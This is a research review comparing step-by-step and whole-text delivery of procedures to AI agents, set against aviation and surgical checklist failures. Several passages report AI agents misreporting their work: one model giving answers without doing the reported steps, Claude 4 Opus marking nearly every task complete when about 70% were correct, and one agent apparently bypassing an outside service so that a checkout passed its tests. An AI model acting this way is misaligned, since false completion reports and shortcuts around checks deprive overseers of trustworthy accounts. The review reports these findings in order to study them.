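The averages hide large differences between domains. This table gives grounded success in five of the 12, again with whole-text delivery first.

| Domain | Ministral | DeepSeek | GLM | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic spoofing detection | 6% to 64% | 9% to 68% | 50% to 72% | 52% to 72% |
| Patient intake | 59% to 70% | 88% to 86% | 48% to 100% | 98% to 91% |
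| Know your business | 31% to 40% | 41% to 39% | 50% to 56% | 41% to 59% |
| Referral abuse, harder version | 60% to 38% | 95% to 83% | 94% to 84% | 96% to 85% |
| Video classification | 60% to 44% | 81% to 59% | 84% to 53% | 83% to 65% |

The biggest improvements came where agents had often abandoned the whole SOP. Ministral's overall gain depends heavily on traffic spoofing, where its score rose by 58 points. Its unweighted average gain across the other 11 domains is only between one and two points. Step-by-step delivery may therefore help a small model much more with an SOP it can't follow at all than with one it already follows fairly well, where it may help little.

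Step-by-step delivery did worst in video classification, with an average loss of 21.6 points. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the agents' inability to look ahead in SOPs with many branches. Suppose the hospital's SOP says at step three to choose a department, and at step five that children must go to the paediatric clinic. An agent with the whole text can choose the paediatric clinic straight away, but one that has seen only step three will choose urology for a child, and the server may not let it go back when it reaches step five.

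The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but a comparison within SOP-Bench supports it. The benchmark has two versions of an SOP for detecting abuse of a referral scheme, an easier one with three tools and three possible outcomes and a harder one with six tools and seven possible penalties. Step-by-step delivery lowered grounded success by about 6 points on the easier version and 14 on the harder one. With step-by-step delivery, each model gave only about half a dozen ungrounded correct answers across all 12 domains, so most of the successes lost in video classification must have been wrong answers, not correct answers that failed the adherence measure.

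### Mistakes that an obedient agent repeats

An agent that sees one step at a time also has less chance of noticing a mistake in the SOP. In pilot runs on customer service, step-by-step delivery scored 14 points lower than whole-text delivery. The SOP put the decision to escalate a case before the check for whether it was already resolved, so the agent labelled resolved cases as escalated. An agent with the whole text can read ahead and find the label that fits better.

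The step reports made the fault easier to find by showing which steps had gone wrong. Schabert and Peters gave the reports to another agent, which put the two questions in the right order in under a minute, and the deficit shrank to 4 points. A consistent mistake is easier to diagnose than an occasional one, but it puts every case that reaches the faulty step at risk until somebody fixes it.

A faulty tool can do the same damage as a faulty instruction. Schabert and Peters excluded a fourteenth domain, warehouse inspection, because its mock barcode checker based its answer on whether the order number was odd or even. Its answers differed from the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on it could get at most 59% right. DeepSeek scored 45% when it received the steps one at a time and used the checker as instructed. It scored 57% with the whole SOP, because it ignored the checker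 and read the answer from the data that came with the task.

Schabert and Peters treat this as evidence that accuracy can be misleading when nobody can see how an agent got its answer. They are right if the barcode check is a rule. But a good warehouse worker would also stop trusting a scanner that kept contradicting the paperwork, and would tell a supervisor. The ideal agent would do the same, and neither way of delivering the procedure made that more likely.

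### What else changed between the two conditions

Schabert and Peters say their two conditions differ only in delivery, but they acknowledge other differences in their list of limitations. The agents that worked step by step got shorter instructions, could not see later steps, and got extra advice, such as to treat an empty result from a tool as a success. Any of these differences could have caused the gains or the losses.

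They suggest a version in which the agent gets one step at a time but can ask to see any other. Some cockpit displays offer a similar compromise. *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* (Burian, 2006) describes electronic checklists on which a box marks the current item and moves down as the crew completes each one. Other displays replace a finished item with the next. With the moving box, the crew can keep its place and still see some of what follows, though a screen usually fits far fewer lines than a paper page. A developer could do much the same by giving the model the whole SOP and having the server mark the current step.

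Before the main test, the researchers also corrected SOPs in four domains, using step reports from the same tasks they later used for the test. They made no equivalent corrections based on failures with the whole text. This may have favoured step-by-step delivery. The mock tools made the work easier in both conditions, since they never timed out or changed format as real ones do.

The adherence results also depend on the loose threshold. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, adherence with step-by-step delivery fell from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They argue that this stricter measure is unreliable because SOP-Bench does not list the tools each task requires. Inferring the list from correct runs with either delivery method, whole-text or step-by-step, made the other method look worse. So it is fairly clear that the smallest model skipped less of the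 procedure, but not that the strongest ones did.

Step-by-step delivery was also supposed to make agents more predictable. On dangerous goods, GLM went from six different sequences of tool calls to one. But Ministral became more varied in several domains, going from 44 sequences to 85 on video classification. The server controls the order in which an agent receives the steps, but not what the agent does within each step.

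Step-by-step runs cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as whole-text runs because the model has to process the accumulated conversation again at every step. They also took more than twice as long. The researchers did not cache the repeated part of the input, and doing so would reduce the difference.

### Comparing the screen with a demonstration

The server in this study released the next step as soon as the agent reported on the current one, without checking whether the report was true. Ministral still gave three ungrounded correct answers in "know your business", so it must have either reported steps it had not done or answered before it reached the end of the procedure.

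*OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Baidu that also checks the screen. An expert demonstrates a task on a desktop computer while software records screenshots, clicks and typing. A model turns each recorded action into a written instruction, and the expert adds rules and marks the values that will change from one task to the next. When an agent later does the task, it receives only the material for the current step. After each action, a model compares the new screen with the one that followed the same action in the demonstration. It is supposed to ignore trivial differences, such as the time on the clock. If the screens differ in a way that matters, a person can tell the agent to continue, try again or stop.

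Xiao and colleagues tried this on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power plants. Without an SOP, GPT-5.5 completed three, Opus 4.7 two and Qwen3-VL one. With the system, all three models completed all five.

This result is weak evidence about the value of showing one step at a time or checking the screen, because the comparison agents had no SOP at all. The researchers also counted a task as completed if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in three, and about an even chance of completing all five tasks by this standard. The researchers tested only one part by removing it, the written instructions. Qwen3-VL completed just two tasks when it worked from the raw recording, so describing a button in words seems much more useful than recording where somebody clicked.

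Comparing screens should catch an agent that has opened the wrong page, but it is less suited to catching a wrong value. The expert noticed that models sometimes kept an old value instead of the one the user asked for. Suppose the demonstration set the solar panels at 30° and the user wants 35°. An agent that wrongly enters 30° will produce a screen that matches the demonstration. Ordinary code that compares the field with the user's request would be a better check for this step.

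### Ticked boxes in the operating room

Hospitals have a similar problem with surgical checklists, because the staff who do the work usually also record that they did it. AHRQ PSNet's *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012) reports that Levy and colleagues found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and attributed it to the way the hospital had introduced the list. Trained observers in a study by Singer and colleagues judged that teams had used the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist*. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014) and found that staff often recorded the checklist as complete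 when it was not. One of the researchers was Urbach, whose Ontario study had relied on hospitals' own reports of near-perfect use.

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared checklist records with videos of the same 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital, where a nurse ticks off a 28-item list on a computer. The nurses had recorded 89% of the items as done, but the researchers saw teams complete 47% on video.

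| Item | Operations where the record shows it | Operations where the video shows it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 39 | 45 | Staff always checked it but did not always tick it |
| Pulse oximeter check | 36 | 1 | Staff made the check but did not say so aloud |
| Instrument and sponge count | 42 | 15 | Staff always counted aloud, but often too early |
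| Patient's position | 43 | 0 | Staff mentioned it only at an earlier stage, if at all |
| Team introductions | 43 | 3 | Staff seldom introduced themselves at this stage |

Much of the gap arises because the researchers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A silent check of the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, may protect the patient as well as a spoken one. A sponge count done too early is more worrying, because a sponge could go missing afterwards. The introductions mostly did not happen when they should have, so those ticks were wrong. The study covered one operating room, and other hospitals may keep better or worse records.

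Software can force staff to tick every item on a checklist, but they can tick an item without doing it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a hospital where staff cannot continue documenting an operation until they have ticked every item of the check before the incision. Compliance reached essentially 100%. Schabert and Peters's server similarly withholds the next step until it receives a report. ECRI (2014) reports that one children's hospital raised checklist adherence from 30% of operations to 96% in two years by adapting the list to its own needs and clarifying what each item meant and how to carry it out. This approach is slower than forcing staff to tick every item, but it changes what they understand a tick to mean.

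Agents' claims to have finished can be just as uninformative. When Nandi and colleagues tested Claude 4 Opus on SOP-Bench, it marked practically every task as complete, but only 68% to 72% of its answers were correct, depending on the type of agent. Newer models will do better, but a completion rate that is already near 100% wouldn't show the improvement.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

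On the Boeing 777 and several later airliners, the electronic checklist marks certain items as complete when sensors detect that a switch or lever is in the required position. The pilots have to tick the others themselves. The sensors guard against a tired pilot assuming that a lever is in its usual place. But they can't detect that the crew has moved the wrong lever, for example by shutting down the wrong engine.

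A control in the right position also doesn't prove that the system has responded. Burian points out that if an aircraft system needs ten seconds to finish one step, the checklist has to keep the crew from starting the next step too soon. Phone agents have the same problem when pages load slowly. After an agent taps "Pay", the payment may still fail, and a second tap might charge the patient twice.

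The log of tool calls is an agent's closest equivalent to a sensed item, because software writes it and the agent can't tick it from habit. This makes Schabert and Peters's adherence figures more trustworthy than a hospital's ticked boxes, even with their low threshold. The log doesn't record whether the agent used what the tools returned. In surgery, Roybal, Tsao and colleagues (2018), in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, similarly distinguish completing every part of a checklist from completing it "with intent and meaning". In their survey, 94% of the children's surgeons who responded worked where teams used checklists, but only 55% thought checklists made patients safer.

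Like a ticked box, an agent's report that a step is done comes from whoever did the work and takes almost no effort to make. A false report may do more harm than a false tick. A wrong tick on a surgical record mainly misleads people who read the record later, since the team can still see the patient, but an agent's report goes into its context, and the agent may rely on it for the rest of the task. However, an agent's reports are much easier to check. Møller and colleagues needed cameras, consent from patients and staff, and three people to assess the videos, whereas a developer can have software compare every report with the log. Schabert and Peters had both the reports and the logs but do not say how often the two disagreed, which would have been the closest equivalent of the Copenhagen study.

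For the hospital booking, the best evidence that a step was done depends on the step. The software around the model can record that it displayed the consent notice and that the patient answered, and it can block the agent from tapping "Pay" until then. The hospital's system can confirm the appointment and the payment. Nothing on the phone can confirm that urology was the right department for this patient, so for that step the developer has to rely on the model's judgment or ask the patient.

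## When following a checklist fails pilots and surgical teams

A crew can carry out and confirm every step of a checklist and still be in trouble because its designers had a different situation in mind. Most of the evidence on this comes from aviation, where recorders preserve much of what crews say and do. Each of the four flights described here contradicted a different assumption made by designers: that the crew would have plenty of altitude, that pilots could tell where smoke was coming from, that one particular failure would never happen, and that failures would come a few at a time. These accidents are famous, so they help show how procedures fail but not how often.

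### An engine checklist for high altitude

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines of the Airbus A320 lost almost all their thrust. The captain took over the controls 12 seconds later and called for the Engine Dual Failure checklist five seconds after that. The aircraft came down in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, and all 155 people on board survived.

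Airbus designed the checklist for a failure of both engines above 20,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). It expected such a failure to happen at high altitude because its aircraft spend most of their time there. It had not considered writing a low-altitude version, and other manufacturers and airlines don't seem to have had one readily available either. The checklist was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it.

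| What the checklist required | What happened |
|---|---|
| Turn on the ignition and set the thrust levers to idle | The crew did both |
| Fly at 300 knots, the best speed for a restart | The aircraft was too low and slow to reach it |
| Switch off both engines, wait 30 seconds and switch them on again | The first officer tried the right engine, then the left, which he left off for about 10 seconds |
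| Start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity | The captain had already started it from memory |
| Prepare the aircraft for ditching before reaching 3,000 feet | The crew never reached this part, and the aircraft was below 3,000 feet when it hit the birds |

The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart both engines, which were too damaged to recover. Fuel was still burning in them, so relighting it could not help, but nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots how bad the damage was. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect them to determine this in the time they had. It also found that they had chosen the right checklist, since no other checklist in the handbook covered a forced landing without engines.

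The captain helped most by starting the auxiliary power unit straight away, which kept the aircraft supplied with electricity and preserved the computer protections that stop a pilot from stalling it. The checklist put this step after several that the crew never completed, so if they had followed the order strictly, they would have landed without the unit running.

Relying on memory worked less well for the captain's control of speed. He believed he was flying at the best gliding speed, which he would have found in the second part of the checklist, but he was slower than that for most of the descent. This contributed to the hard landing and the fuselage damage. A low-speed warning might have alerted him, but the system suppressed it because warnings about the ground had priority.

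The older, separate ditching checklist had a step for turning off those ground warnings. In 2005, Airbus combined the ditching steps with the engine checklist because crews said it was difficult to jump from one procedure to another, and it left that step out. The combined checklist was too long for a crew with three minutes, so this crew would not have reached the step even if Airbus had kept it.

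Pilots had not practised anything like this. In US Airways training, double engine failures happened at 25,000 feet, and at least one engine always restarted. The investigators later had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator. They succeeded in eight of 15 usable runs when they turned towards an airport immediately, but failed in the one run that included a 35-second delay for recognizing the problem and deciding what to do. Landing on the river was therefore probably the captain's best option.

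### Smoke from an unknown source

On 2 September 1998, the pilots of Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva, smelled something unusual in the cockpit. A little smoke appeared and soon vanished. A fire was spreading above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no smoke detectors, but the pilots decided that the smoke came from the air conditioning, which pilots generally regarded as a minor problem. The fire killed all 229 people on board.

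Swissair's emergency book contained three checklists for smoke or fumes, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair Checklists for In-Flight Firefighting*. One was for smoke from the air conditioning and another for smoke of unknown origin. To choose between them, a crew had to judge the source by sight and smell. The board's main report, *In-flight fire leading to collision with water*, concluded that people cannot do this reliably.

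The checklist for smoke of unknown origin had the pilots turn off groups of electrical systems until they found the faulty part, and the instruction about landing came last. Finding the fault this way usually took 20 to 30 minutes, but the whole emergency lasted less than 21 minutes.

| Time after the first smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 min 37 s | The crew makes an urgency call and suggests diverting to Boston, about 300 nautical miles behind |
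| 4 min 58 s | The crew chooses Halifax, which is much closer, and starts down |
| 10 min 16 s | The crew decides to dump fuel because the aircraft is too heavy for a normal landing |
| 13 min 7 s | The captain turns off the cabin's electrical supply, the first step for smoke of unknown origin |
| 13 min 31 s | The autopilot disconnects and other systems begin to fail |
| 14 min 4 s | The crew declares an emergency |
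| About 16 min | The earliest possible landing, by the investigators' calculation |
| 20 min 40 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

There is only weak evidence that the pilots died because they were working through a checklist instead of landing. Investigators found no sign that the crew started any checklist when they first noticed the smoke, and the first checklist step in the recordings came 13 minutes later. The recorder did not track the first step of the air conditioning smoke checklist, so the crew may have done it, and they mentioned that checklist after about 12 minutes. They spent much of their time preparing to land at an unfamiliar airport at night. They needed the approach charts, and the flight attendants had to clear away a meal service.

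The investigators also calculated that a perfect emergency descent, begun at the urgency call, would have reached the runway nearly three minutes after systems began to fail. By then the first officer had lost all his main displays, and the fire was coming through the cockpit ceiling. The wing slats failed at some point in the last few minutes, and the fire may also have disabled the automatic brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the crew could not have kept control long enough to land.

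A writer for the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) disagreed with the investigators, arguing that the pilots would have had time to land if they had known more about the fire and diverted earlier and more aggressively. The writer arranged to test several diversions in an MD-11 simulator. However, the crew had no way to learn how serious the fire was, and an earlier descent might not have gained much because the investigators' calculation already used the best starting point for reaching Halifax quickly. The investigators' conclusion is more convincing, particularly since their calculation assumed an aircraft with no faults.

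The one checklist step the captain is known to have taken may have made conditions in the cockpit worse. Turning off the cabin's electrical supply stopped the fans drawing air towards the back of the aircraft. Air above the ceiling then began to flow forward, carrying heat and smoke towards the pilots, and the autopilot disconnected 24 seconds later. Isolating electrical systems makes sense when a faulty component is producing the smoke, but it could not put out a fire that had already spread to the insulation.

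The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* lists inadequate smoke checklists as an additional risk, but not as something shown to have played a direct role in the accident. In *TSB Recommendation A00-18*, the board still asked regulators to ensure that crews prepare to land quickly when smoke of unknown origin appears. A crew facing a slower fire might have time to land, which the Swissair 111 crew did not.

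### A failure with no procedure

On 19 July 1989, a disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart at 37,000 feet. The fragments disabled all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems, which moved the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The captain called for the engine shutdown checklist, the correct one for a failed engine. While going through it, the second officer saw that hydraulic pressure and fluid were at zero, and the first officer reported that he could not control the aircraft.

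The crew of United Airlines Flight 232 had no checklist for a total loss of hydraulic controls. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) found that the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all considered such a failure too unlikely to need one. John Gallipault, who ran a private safety institute, told reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying* that engineers expected it about once in 300 years.

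The captain reduced power on the left engine, and the aircraft, which had been rolling to the right, came level. The crew also deployed a generator driven by the passing air to run a backup hydraulic pump, but this did nothing. From then on they steered with the two remaining engines. An off-duty DC-10 flight instructor travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles, one in each hand, while the captain and first officer tried the other controls.

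The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed. The aircraft was travelling at about 215 knots and descending at 1,620 feet a minute when its right wing dropped and struck the runway. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the crash and one more died a month later. It was remarkable that 184 survived, since pilots who later tried similar landings in a simulator found them practically impossible to train for.

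United 232 is good evidence that skilled people can sometimes cope without a procedure. But the captain had nearly 30,000 hours at the airline, and an instructor happened to be in first class. Although the crew had no checklist for the main problem, they kept using the procedures that still applied, such as dumping fuel and lowering the landing gear by the alternate method.

### Dozens of faults at once

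On 4 November 2010, an engine disk burst on Qantas Flight 32 as the Airbus A380 climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, debris ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. The pilots received dozens of fault messages, many of which called for a separate procedure. Designers had provided for each fault, but crews normally expect to deal with only a few at a time.

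The crew flew a holding pattern near Singapore and spent about 50 minutes on the messages. Five pilots were in the cockpit because the captain was having a routine check, so they had more help than most crews. They did not follow the messages that called for moving fuel between tanks, because fuel was leaking from the left wing and they did not know whether the pipes and pumps were intact.

The ATSB's official report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), states that the crew completed the required actions and landed safely. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, the investigators also praised the crew for following standard operating procedures. The investigators evidently did not consider it a breach for the crew to decline an action that could have made a leak worse, so pilots at this airline could follow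 procedures and still judge whether an instruction applied.

The crew had time to be thorough because the aircraft was still flying and no fire was spreading. Fifty minutes was more than twice as long as the Swissair pilots had between the first smell and the crash. A crew may not know at the start which kind of emergency it has, so either piece of advice, "work through the checklists" or "just land", will sometimes be wrong.

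### Finding the checklist, leaving it and combining several

In *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2005), NASA researchers Burian, Barshi and Dismukes discuss what makes emergencies difficult for crews who have checklists, drawing on 107 incident reports. Twenty-two of the reports described textbook emergencies, which crews train for and have good checklists for. Crews handled 86% of these well, but only 7% of the other 85. The gap partly reflects how hard the other situations were. The reports were also voluntary, and the researchers themselves judged what counted as handling a situation well.

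A crew first has to find the right checklist. Burian notes that designers help by giving each list a clear title, a description of the fault and sometimes a picture of the warning light. Some electronic systems bring up the list automatically. On the A320, however, a double engine failure was one of six cases in which pilots had to ignore the procedure on the screen and use the handbook. The first officer of Flight 1549 knew this at once because he had just finished training on the aircraft, but another pilot might have lost several seconds.

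A checklist whose title matches the fault can still give the wrong instructions. Burian explains that pilots have had trouble with hydraulic failures on the ground because the checklist was for a failure in flight.

Abandoning a checklist is difficult partly because stress makes people fix their attention on the most obvious threat. A pilot watching a fuel gauge fall may miss other information that would change the plan. Stress also reduces working memory and makes it harder to switch tasks. The NTSB describes crews becoming "stuck" in a checklist and completing steps that are no longer appropriate. It cites the engine restart attempts on Flight 1549 as an example, though that crew had no clear sign that it was time to stop.

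A crew facing several faults may need several checklists, and one checklist can also refer them to another or to a table of figures. Pilots can lose their place each time they switch. Airbus found that combining the lists reduces the switching but makes the combined checklist longer. A NASA study, *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, therefore examined whether pilots could find the correct list and whether they could complete only the items relevant to their situation.

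### Two simulator experiments

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how well pilots recognize an emergency when they don't expect it. They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them three emergencies they practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure during takeoff. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as they are usually presented in training and in a less predictable form.

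When the events came in the familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and much alike. When the events came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal from pilot to pilot. The pilots knew the correct responses, which they gave in the familiar form, but they had trouble recognizing the event and choosing the response. A written checklist would have been little help in the first seconds, because a pilot has to identify a stall before looking up the checklist for it. With only 18 pilots and three events, the study is too small to show how large the effect is for emergencies in general, but it compared each pilot with himself or herself, so differences in skill can't easily explain the result.

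An earlier experiment suggests that a more helpful checklist can make pilots check the aircraft less carefully. For *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani had airline crews fly a NASA simulator in which both engines were in trouble and the signs conflicted. The procedure pointed towards shutting down the left engine, which was the healthier one. Some crews had a paper checklist, while others had an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's state and marked items complete by itself.

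In the simulation, 75% of crews with the self-marking checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with the paper one. They also discussed less information before deciding. Only about a dozen crews took part, so the result could easily have been different with another dozen. Sensed checklists reduce false ticks by confirming switch positions, but the result is still a useful warning that they can also encourage a crew to stop asking whether moving a switch was a good idea.

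Mosier and colleagues had a similar worry about memory items. Crews that did steps from memory also tended to gather less information before acting. Crews memorize actions to perform them quickly, so some loss of thought may be unavoidable, but it does the most harm when the first diagnosis is wrong.

### Sticking to a procedure and departing from it

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail*, describes two ways people get into trouble when a procedure does not fit the situation. They may keep to the procedure despite signs that they should change course, and investigators blame them for being inflexible. Or they may adapt the procedure without knowing enough about the situation or what their changes will do, and investigators blame them for not following the rules. Telling people to follow procedures more strictly makes the first failure more likely, while telling them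 to be flexible makes the second more likely. Dekker recommends training people to judge when and how to adapt.

Dekker illustrates the first failure with Swissair 111. In his account, the captain wanted to go through the checklists, while the first officer was keener to get down quickly. The Canadian report, published the same year, fits this account poorly. It found little sign of early checklist use, and its calculations imply that a more flexible crew would have died too. The pilots' main difficulty was that they did not know they had a fire, and being more flexible would not have helped them find out.

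Flight 1549 is a better example of a procedure getting in the way, but even there the crew did not fail because of rigidity. One pilot worked down the checklist while the other flew the aircraft, started the power unit out of checklist order and chose a place to land. It is easy to call the half-minute wasted on restart attempts rigid now that an investigation has established what was wrong, but that time would have been well spent if the engines had been less damaged.

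### When departing from the procedure did the harm

Accidents chosen because a checklist did not fit will make checklists look bad. In *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals*, Turner and Huntley (1991) instead reviewed 21 US accidents and incidents between 1983 and October 1986 in which investigators suspected a checklist problem. The crew had not followed the checklist properly in 15 cases and had not used it at all in five. In the remaining case, the manufacturer's checklist was inadequate. Seventeen of the 21 aircraft were badly damaged or destroyed.

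The count of twenty cases to one supports using normal checklists, but it doesn't show what a crew should do when a non-normal checklist does not fit the situation. Crews use normal checklists on every flight and seldom meet a situation that nobody foresaw, so they have far more chances to fail by not following a checklist than by following one that doesn't fit. Investigators can also see an omitted item much more easily than a missing procedure. A crew that correctly completed a list that was wrong for the situation might not have appeared under checklist problems.

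Most of those crews also forgot or neglected steps instead of deciding to change them. A Continental Airlines crew that ran off the end of a runway at LaGuardia in March 1994 probably did the same. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that investigators found 11 violations of the airline's checklist procedures. The pilots had not turned on the heating for the probes that measure airspeed, so ice caused false readings and they abandoned the takeoff too late.

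The crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, in January 1989 is closer to Dekker's second failure. A fan blade broke in the left engine, causing heavy vibration and smoke. The captain reasoned from what he knew of the air conditioning that the smoke was coming from the right engine, so the pilots throttled that engine back. By coincidence, the vibration and smoke then eased, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis, and they shut the right engine down.

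The left engine failed as the pilots approached the airport, and 47 of the 126 people on board died. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded that the pilots had reacted too early and contrary to their training, before they had taken in the readings on the engine instruments. They had used their own judgment, relying on knowledge that was plausible but wrong. The language models that closed the Seminole's cowl flap to starve a fire made the same kind of mistake.

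A single crew can make both a good and a harmful departure from procedure within minutes. In 1996, a DC-10 cargo flight had an uncontrollable fire on board, and the first officer began slowing to 250 knots, the legal limit below 10,000 feet. As Burian recounts, the captain told him to "keep the speed up". The captain had a good reason to break the speed regulation and legal authority to do so in an emergency, and he understood what the limit was for and the consequences of ignoring it. But the crew also failed to release the cabin pressure properly, simply because they missed the step. This delayed their escape after landing, though everyone got out.

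In these cases, how well the crew understood the situation seems to matter more than whether they tended to obey or improvise. The Kegworth pilots departed from their training because they thought the wrong engine was faulty, and pilots in the NASA simulator made a similar mistake by following a checklist. Nobody appears to have measured how often crews in the same unanticipated situation do better by following the procedure or by departing from it, and accident reports leave out many of the cases that ended well.

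### Wrong diagnoses in the operating room

The evidence from surgery and anaesthesia is more limited. Most operating rooms have no equivalent of a cockpit voice recorder, and published investigations seldom reconstruct a crisis second by second. The crisis-checklist simulations provide little evidence about emergencies that no checklist covers, because every simulated emergency had a matching list.

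In *The Use of Cognitive Aids During Simulated Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Arrests*, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied trainee doctors who had cards listing treatments for different heart rhythms. Some of the trainees picked the wrong card and followed it. A card may make this kind of mistake harder to notice, because each later step looks correct when checked against the card. The study involved trainees and a mannequin, so an experienced team might choose better or correct itself sooner.

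Anaesthetists have long worried about fixation, in which a doctor keeps to a first diagnosis or plan despite evidence against it. In a well-known British case from 2005, Elaine Bromiley went into hospital for a routine sinus operation, and the anaesthetists could neither get a tube into her windpipe nor give her enough oxygen by other means. Existing guidance for that emergency was to make an opening in the neck, but the doctors kept trying to insert the tube. A nurse had fetched the equipment and told them it was ready, but they did not use it, and Bromiley died about two weeks later.

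An independent review by the anaesthetist Michael Harmer described how the team kept trying to insert the tube and lost track of time. They stuck rigidly to their own plan, when moving to the next step of the written guidance might have saved the patient. A checklist can therefore break fixation as well as cause it, provided that somebody opens it and the others listen.

*The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) describes two ways doctors went wrong when treating a simulated patient whose breathing tube was blocked. Of the 39 doctors, some fixated on one diagnosis, such as a spasm of the airways, and kept treating it. Others had plenty of ideas but moved from one to the next without testing any properly. The doctors who did best acted on a diagnosis, checked whether the patient improved and dropped the diagnosis if not. Being more open-minded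 would have helped the first group but perhaps harmed the second.

In *The Problem with Checklists*, Catchpole and Russ (2015) object to treating a checklist as a simple fix that medicine can borrow from aviation. They argue that its success depends on its design, on how a hospital introduces it and on whether staff already have the skills the task requires. They did not test this in an experiment, but it fits the cases here. The trainees with the wrong card had usable instructions but lacked the diagnosis that would have led them to the right card. Bromiley's doctors had the skills to make an opening in the neck, or could have asked a surgeon in the room who did, but nobody took charge of the decision to stop trying to insert the tube.

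## When a written procedure makes an agent fail

Researchers can come close to repeating an agent's run without its written procedure. They can start the agent on the same task from the same state, once with the procedure and once without, and see whether the result changes. Accident investigators can work out how a crew got into trouble with a checklist, but they cannot fly the same flight again without it.

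Most of these experiments use skills, the most common form of procedure developers gave agents in 2026. A skill usually has a short description of when to use it, followed by steps, examples and final checks. The agent reads the descriptions of the available skills and decides which to load.

### Skills made from good and bad runs

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, had agents attempt a set of tasks many times without help, and kept the tasks that the agents sometimes completed and sometimes failed. They turned each task's runs into two aids. One was a cleaned-up record of what the agent had done, which still contained many of its wrong turns. The other was a skill that a language model wrote from the same runs. The agents then attempted the tasks again with the record, the skill or no aid.

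In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill, 55.9% with the record and 59.1% with no aid. The skill's 6-point lead over the record is probably real, since its confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. Its 2.8-point lead over no aid could be due to chance, since that interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 8.

These averages include skills that the researchers deliberately made from bad material. They built each aid from five past runs, of which anywhere from zero to five had succeeded. The table compares aids built from five successful runs with aids built from none. Agents do the Terminal-Bench tasks by typing commands, while SkillsBench tests skills on tasks from 11 fields.

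| Model and tasks | No aid | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

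Agents given skills made only from failed runs did worse than agents given no aid in all six settings. The model that wrote the skills was instructed to turn the failures into warnings, but a list of things to avoid doesn't show an agent how to succeed. In five of the six settings, agents also did worse with these skills than with the record of the same failed runs. This may be because agents could see from the record where the runs had gone wrong, while the skills presented the same material as a tidy list of steps.

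The gains of 11 to 29 points from successful runs are probably larger than a developer should expect, because the agents used each skill on the task it came from. This is like writing an SOP from five successful bookings with one urologist and testing it on a sixth with the same urologist. The researchers told the skill-writing model to leave out file paths and task-specific data, but this wouldn't remove all of the advantage of testing on the same task. The skills made from failures had the same advantage and still did harm.

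Jiang and colleagues also had a language model compare the runs and judge how each aid had affected them. By its judgments, skills helped by giving the agent a usable order of actions or checks in 65.7% of cases, and by supplying missing facts in only 4.5%. One task was to speed up a web shop's checkout, which depends on several requests to an outside service. The agent with no aid produced a checkout so fast that it had apparently bypassed the service. The agent with the record made the requests in an inefficient order and missed the time limit. The agent with the skill followed its advice to start each request as soon as the necessary information was ready, and passed every test.

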